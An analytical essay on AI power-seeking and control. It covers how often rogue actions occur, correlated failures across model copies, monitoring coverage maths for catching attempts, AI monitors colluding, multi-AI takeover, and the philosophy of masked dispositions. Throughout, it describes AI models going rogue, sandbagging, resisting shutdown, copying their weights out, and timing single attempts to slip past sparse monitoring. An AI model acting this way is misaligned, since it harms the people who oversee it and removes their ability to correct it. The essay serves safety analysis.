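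Tests would probably miss a rate this low. A developer that did 10,000 test runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even these figures assume that rogue options come up as often in tests as in real work.

TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search of its hacking evaluations found three incidents spanning six of 141,006 runs. That is about four in 100,000, somewhat above the illustrative rate. But these models were told to hack something and had no cyber safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to office work. All six runs also involved the same mistaken internet connection, so they weren't independent.

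### When copies behave alike

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, something affects every copy at once, such as a software update that accidentally gives them all administrator access. On that day, 1% of the million runs take a rogue option, and on other days none do.

| | Independent runs | Shared trigger |
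|---|---|---|
| Average cases per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no cases | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Cases on a day when there are any | Usually 5 to 15 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with no cases | Practically zero | 69% |

When runs are independent, operators get a steady supply of small incidents to learn from. A shared trigger can produce the same average, but operators will probably see no incidents for a year and then thousands on one day. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery could serve as the trigger.

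The rate of one in 100,000 could also reflect uncertainty about the model. There might be a 99% chance that it never takes a rogue option and a 1% chance that it takes one about once in every 1,000 runs. A million runs a day would then produce either no cases or about 1,000 a day. This is easier to manage than a rare trigger, because a small trial would soon show which is true, unless the model behaves differently during trials.

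Using several models only partly reduces the problem. Carlsmith expects copies of the same weights to be highly correlated in their alignment. He thinks some correlation plausibly persists between differently fine-tuned versions of a model, between generations, and between models that different companies trained with similar techniques.

### Claim 5.1: repeated attempts and a chance to stop them

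More attempts also mean more chances to catch one. Anthropic relies on this in Claim 5.1 of its August 2026 report to conclude that people are likely to prevent certain catastrophic harms from its internal use of models. It reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors can see them, and that Anthropic would probably detect at least one and then probably prevent the harm.

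The middle two steps can be put into a formula. If monitors examine a share *v* of activity and recognise a share *d* of the attempts they examine, the chance of catching at least one of *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *vd*)^*k*.

Suppose *d* is 80%. If monitors examine half of all activity, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. If they examine only 0.2%, the share given earlier for the traffic behind the cyber incidents, the chance is about 1.6%, and it reaches 80% only after 1,000 attempts. Claim 5.1 is therefore quite convincing where coverage is good, but where coverage is poor it is convincing only if there are a great many attempts.

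Correlation between attempts weakens the argument. If there is a 10% chance that monitors can't recognise a particular kind of attempt, the chance of missing every such attempt is at least 10%, however many there are. If a shared trigger caused 10,000 attempts on one day, monitors would almost certainly notice some of them, but staff might have only hours to respond. A model that waits for a good opportunity might also make only one attempt.

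AI companies sometimes act firmly when they detect a problem, but restricting one model can shift work to others. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. When it put extra restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week across the reinforcement learning workloads it examined, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. If the other models have the same fault, restricting one model removes less risk than it seems to.

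Claim 5.1 covers only catastrophes that are still reversible when somebody notices. Once a model has copied its weights to an outside machine, catching its next attempt won't recover them. Anthropic addresses irreversible threats in Claim 5.3 and still thinks people would probably prevent a catastrophe. Claim 5.1 also excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model does slightly worse than it could across a lot of safety research. A monitor may have nothing distinct to catch, because no single piece of work has to look like an attempt. Anthropic argues in Claim 5.2 that this is likely to be mitigated too.

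The claim does not cover use by Anthropic's customers either. Anthropic considers catastrophe less likely there, partly because it expects customers to use the models less heavily and more conservatively than its own staff do, but it calls successful prevention only "somewhat likely". Johnston and colleagues found growth among Codex users, which suggests that this expectation could become outdated, though Codex is a competitor's product. The claim also excludes unknown pervasive misalignment and smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company.

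### When a safety case lapses

A safety case can become invalid when the setting changes. The software company could truthfully have argued that its assistant was safe because a person had to approve every new server. That argument fails once the assistant starts its fourth job, even if the assistant's test results are still accurate.

A strict inability argument is more durable because it doesn't depend on restrictions, but it can still fail as the number of runs grows. If a system fails all 300 tests, its success rate could still be about 1%, which would produce about 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

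A developer shouldn't need a new safety case for every small change in settings, but some changes undermine an assumption that the old case probably relied on.

| Change | Question to reopen |
|---|---|
| The agent can spend money, create accounts or handle passwords | Which rogue options no longer require a break-in? |
| Someone removes a human approval | What would now stop a harmful request? |
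| Runs become much longer, or the agent can keep notes | Do the tests cover runs of this length? |
| Agents can communicate or share files | What could they do with their combined permissions? |
| The number of runs grows tenfold | Is the tested failure rate still low enough? |
| The agent helps to train or monitor other models | Could one fault disable the safeguard as well? |
| Monitors cover a smaller share of the activity | Would anyone still notice an attempt in time? |

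Some developers already have rules of this kind. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The second rule should cover a new connection to a cloud account, but it's less clear that it covers growth in use alone. If use doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold in the six months between reviews. At the illustrative rate, a company that went from 1,000 runs a day to 64,000 would go from one expected case every 100 days to about two every three days, possibly without adding any integrations.

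### Power that people hand over

The assistant in its fifth job controls all the company's cloud accounts, though it may never have sought that control. Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking requires active efforts by the AI, so a system can remain practically PS-aligned while people give it a great deal of power.

Claude, for example, led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer makes the final decision, but that is a real check only if the engineer has the time and knowledge to refuse.

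People at OpenAI have handed over much more of the work than of the decisions to AI agents. The company says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output in August, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed a person to intervene at least once.

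People can see the power they delegate to AI systems and can in principle take it back, but this gets harder as they come to depend on the systems. In 2026, attendance fell at sessions where several OpenAI teams helped researchers fix their experiments in person, and one team stopped holding them. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A company that really made such a trade might later have nobody on staff who could do the agents' work.

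An AI with foreign goals could also do harm with the authority it already has. The grid system needed no extra authority to cut off town B. If its operators later tried to take it off the grid, resisting would count as power-seeking, because the system would be trying to keep power in an unintended way. It would also start from a much stronger position than a system that had to break in.

### Global vulnerability

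Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability conditions" for situations in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs do not choose to seek it, because people successfully restrict the AIs' options, or through a combination of the two. If people stopped actively restricting the AIs in such a situation, one or more AIs would have a non-trivial chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

People in this position could still be trying to close off every rogue option. Carlsmith uses a separate term, vulnerability to motivations, for when they have given up on closing them all and rely at least partly on the AIs not wanting to take those that remain. For example, a developer might know that its model could get past the security measures and copy itself out, but count on it not wanting to. Carlsmith also distinguishes easy power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed and therefore more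 dangerous, from attempts that could well fail.

The danger could come from several AI systems rather than a single dominant one. They might cooperate, for instance if an AI monitor approved another system's behaviour despite recognising it as a bid for power. They might also go rogue separately. If one company's model went rogue and people asked another company's model to help stop it, the second model might also stop following instructions.

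A takeover by several AIs requires more explanation than a takeover by one. All the AIs involved must be misaligned. If they cooperate, they must be able to coordinate, and they must prefer an agreement with one another to an agreement with some group of humans. Dividing the gains among AIs with different values, however, leaves less for each. If they act separately, they must act close enough in time that people can't respond to them one by one. Widespread use of the same model makes some of this easier to explain, because its copies probably share the same faults and may meet the same trigger on the same day.

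Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid creating an AI that could easily take over on its own, mainly because other powerful AIs would help to restrain it. People would then depend on those AIs, so weaker forms of global vulnerability look much harder to avoid. Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to one of these weaker forms, and treats the chance that people would then lose control as a separate question.

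In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not sustain them against a determined response. This suggests that the vulnerability was limited to individual AI companies, which can still investigate, shut down their agents and carry on with their human staff. That would be much harder in an economy where agents managed most of the accounts, wrote most of the software and monitored one another. Separate companies could create such an economy by approving one reasonable permission at a time.

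## Whether a system held back only by lack of means counts as aligned

Suppose the software company's assistant stays in its first job, answering questions in a chat window, and never sees a promising way to get a copy of itself running. It isn't intent-aligned, but it may well be practically PS-aligned, because it doesn't seek power on the inputs it receives. People disagree about which of these properties developers should aim for, and about whether good behaviour that depends on a lack of means counts as alignment.

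### The omnipotence test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed a very demanding standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016). Developers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. The AI passes if it would remain aligned, or would at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. It could pass without using its power well, for example by noticing that something strange had happened and suspending itself. But if developers expect their AI to do harm in the imagined situation, Yudkowsky says they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the situation is.

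Yudkowsky compares this to NASA finding that its code would crash and blow up a rocket if four planets lined up. Even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century, engineers would conclude that the program had a serious flaw, which might also show up in some more ordinary way.

The worry is that developers can't be very confident about what an advanced AI is unable to do. Programmers who plan to watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will happen faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI itself detect a new ability and pause until someone approves its use.

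The formula described earlier shows how much more the test demands than ordinary good behaviour does. With the original values, an AI that sees a 0.4 chance of success (*p*) will hold back if its aversion to the path, *c*, is at least 18. Omnipotence raises *p* to 1, so the AI holds back only if *c* is at least *S* − *N*, which is 90. An omnipotent AI also doesn't need to lie or hack along the way, so all 90 must come from an aversion to acting without permission.

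Yudkowsky also objects to an AI that searches for a way to harm people and doesn't find one. He argues that the developers chose how to use the computing power that went into the search and should have had it do something else. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), he applies the same thinking to off switches and says developers should first ask how to build an agent that doesn't mind someone pressing the switch.

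A system can meet this second demand and still fail the omnipotence test. A grid system too weak to think of taking over the neighbour's power stations isn't searching for a way to do it, but if it were omnipotent, it would presumably cut off town B whenever that served its goal. A better planner that keeps looking for a way into the neighbour's network and never finds one fails both the demand and the test.

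A box can still serve as a backup if the design fails, but the design shouldn't depend on it. Yudkowsky would put the hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the AI turned out to want unapproved contact with the outside world.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith partly agrees. He calls it "at the least, a red flag" about a project if its AI would seize power in some physically possible circumstances. But people ultimately care about how the AI behaves on the inputs it actually gets.

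People don't hold one another to Yudkowsky's standard, since society doesn't ask anyone to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Carlsmith questions whether anyone deserves such trust. Few people would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the likely return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Carlsmith thinks almost everyone would seek some kind of power if it were easy enough to get and keep.

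This comparison is weaker than it looks. Human society works partly because people have roughly similar abilities, and Carlsmith admits that superintelligent AIs might upset that balance. The test is also easier than the comparison suggests, because an AI can pass by stopping and asking for help. And developers have some choice about what they build, whereas nobody designs people from scratch.

Carlsmith also objects that it may be unclear which agent the test refers to. There may be no single "omnipotent Joe", let alone a single omnipotent version of the Coca-Cola company. An agent's goals may be too vague to determine what it would do with every option open, and different ways of making it more capable could produce different agents. Carlsmith suggests asking instead what a system would do after a specific process, such as a particular kind of retraining or a particular increase in its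 computing resources.

That is a good objection when a system lacks ability, because imagining an omnipotent version of a very small language model means inventing most of its mind. The objection is much less convincing when a system lacks only access. We can clearly ask what the skilled grid system would do if someone connected it to the neighbour's network, because the same system would be making the choice.

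In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that safe motives don't have to be perfect. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI is safe if schmonesty also rules out the dangerous lies the AI will have a chance to tell. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats reliably without using quite the same concept of a cat as people do. Carlsmith suspects that small errors matter less when an AI only has to reject certain actions than when it reshapes the world to maximise some value.

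The incidents of 2026 support Yudkowsky's warning about relying on an AI's limits. OpenAI assumed that its sandboxes would hold, and the UK AI Security Institute relied for too long on an assumption about what its agents could do. But nobody can reliably measure a model's goals, so no developer can currently show that a capable model passes the omnipotence test. The test is therefore more useful for finding assumptions than for approving releases. If a developer expects its AI to do harm once it learns some fact or gains some skill, the safety case needs good evidence that the AI won't learn that fact or gain that skill.

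### Too weak, or only shut in

Under Carlsmith's definitions, a system can be fully PS-aligned simply because it is too weak to seek power on any input. A skilled system that lacks only access can at most be practically PS-aligned.

The definition of full PS-alignment seems to have a defect. It counts a system that wants to rule the world but is too weak to seek power as fully PS-aligned. It excludes a capable system that wants what its operators want except on one bizarre input that it will never receive, though most people would rather trust the capable system with a power station.

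This odd result applies to fewer systems than it seems to. Carlsmith devised the terms for systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. Such a system is unlikely to be too weak to seek power on every possible input. Many current models probably can't count as aligned through weakness either, because an input could include a manual that teaches them skills they lack.

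The distinction between inputs and other changes has some strange results. If the grid system learns hacking from a document and then attacks its neighbour, it was never fully PS-aligned. If engineers instead teach it to hack by adjusting its weights and it then attacks, it still counts as having been fully PS-aligned before the change. This is reasonable in a definition meant to describe one particular system, but calling a system "fully PS-aligned" does not mean that its goals are good or that the next version will be PS-aligned too.

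### The glass in the packing case

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about fragile objects. A disposition, such as fragility, is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. On the simplest account, calling a glass fragile just means that it would break if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird: a glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, yet it still seems fragile. The packing "masks" the disposition without removing it. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is still disposed to kill even if someone who swallows it could take an antidote.

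Mumford notes in *Dispositions* (1998) that having a belief means being disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances, and much the same seems true of having a goal. An AI with the right kind of foreign goal is disposed to seek power when it sees a good enough chance.

A sandbox that withstands an agent's attack is like packing material that keeps a glass from breaking when it is struck. An agent that sees no way out and doesn't try to escape is more like a glass that nobody has struck. In both cases the disposition remains. A monitor that shuts the agent down as soon as it starts to misbehave is like another device from this literature, which makes a live wire go dead just before anyone touches it. The wire never shocks anyone, but it is live until the device acts. Philosophers call the wire's disposition to shock "finkish".

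Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen disagree about the glass. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Their position is close to Carlsmith's later view that an AI's alignment is relative to its environment and level of capability.

The philosopher David Lewis held that dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself, so an exact duplicate must share them. On this view, the packed glass is fragile because a duplicate of it standing unpacked on a bare table would be fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis's own treatment of packed glasses is hard to reconcile with this view. The argument is especially relevant to AI because models are easy to duplicate exactly. Anyone who copies a model's weights to an unrestricted machine has the same model without the restrictions.

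Who is right about the word hardly matters for safety, because both sides expect the glass to break once someone unpacks it. But an operator who follows Choi and Gundersen has to mention the sandbox every time they describe a system as "not disposed to seek power", because omitting it is dangerous if the system would seek power outside.

### Can a system be disposed to do what it can't attempt?

Weakness is harder to classify because it is part of the system. Choi imagines an object with the structure of a fragile glass and a further internal property that would remove that structure as soon as anything struck the object. Choi says the object isn't fragile, since its protection is part of the object itself, but several philosophers disagree. A trained aversion that stops an AI whenever it considers seizing power raises much the same question.

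A system that can't form a plan is different again, because it lacks something that power-seeking requires, rather than being held back from it. In philosophy, the "causal basis" of a disposition is the property that, together with the right conditions, produces the behaviour. For power-seeking, the basis includes foreign goals, some knowledge of the world and enough skill to plan. A weak system may have only the goals. It is like epoxy resin without hardener, which won't set however long you leave it, but will set once someone adds the hardener.

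A system too weak to plan probably isn't disposed to seek power, though an upgrade could give it that disposition. A system that can plan, but holds back because it sees that its plan would fail, already has the disposition, because it would act if it had a better chance.

| What keeps the system from seeking power | Fully PS-aligned? | Disposed to seek power? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't form a plan, and no input could teach it to | Yes | Probably not, but an upgrade could change that |
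| It can plan, but sees that its plan would fail | No, if some input would offer it a better chance | Yes |
| It has the skill but no access | No | Yes, or "yes, without the restriction" for Choi and Gundersen |
| Its goals give it no reason to seek power on any input | Yes | No |

On this view, Carlsmith's definitions follow a real difference between systems. But they don't distinguish the system in the first row from the one in the last, even though the two have very different goals.

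The boundary may also be a matter of degree. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, which allows one glass to be more fragile than another. On this view, a model that took a rogue option in 40 of 1,000 varied test scenarios would be more disposed to seek power than one that took it in two. But it is hard to decide which cases to include and how much each should count. Developers face the same problem when they choose test scenarios, and an unrepresentative set could make a model look less dangerous than it is.

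### What depends on the answer

If a model behaves well because of its goals, its record is some evidence about how a successor trained in a similar way will behave, but not conclusive evidence, because developers can change a system's objectives while improving its abilities. The record is almost no evidence about the successor if the model behaves well because it can't plan, since the upgrade may add that ability. Developers can learn more from a skilled model in a sandbox, provided that they test it. They can give a copy what looks like a way out and watch what it does, although a capable model may recognise the test.

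Lack of ability is a better protection than lack of opportunity when someone wants to give a system more access. Connecting the unskilled grid system to the neighbour's network might cause an accident but is unlikely to start a takeover, whereas connecting the skilled one could well start one. Carlsmith hopes that developers can limit large capability improvements to times when an AI has no rogue options, then train and test it at its new level before using it for anything risky. This would avoid changing its abilities and its opportunities at the same time.

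An AI must eventually go from inputs where it couldn't successfully go rogue to inputs where it could, and real opportunities may tempt it more or reveal that its refusals were shallow. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that the rest of the problem would be much easier if developers could establish that the AI wasn't faking good behaviour, because it wouldn't be trying to hide how it would behave later. Developers could also make the two kinds of input more alike by checking a random sample of the AI's real work. If the AI can't tell which tasks they will check, the dangerous inputs needn't look any different from the ones it was trained on.

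Whether a model needs more training on its goals depends on what its developer wants to do with it. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions that glass-blowers anneal a new joint, a heat treatment that makes it less fragile. Packing the glass would protect it but leave it just as fragile, and a secure sandbox similarly restricts a model without changing its goals. The sandbox is perhaps enough if the developer will always keep the model there and never build on it. A developer who plans to give the model wider access, or train a stronger version, needs to change its goals.

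In Carlsmith's view, that training mainly has to make the AI reject rogue options on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, which doesn't require perfect values. But the more options an AI has, the more likely it is to find one that its training didn't rule out. An AI that refuses to lie, for instance, may find a way to gain power without lying. Carlsmith therefore has more hope for AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, and wants to use their work to find an alternative to building superintelligences with strange motives. Relying on such a superintelligence to turn down power might work, but Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to avoid it.
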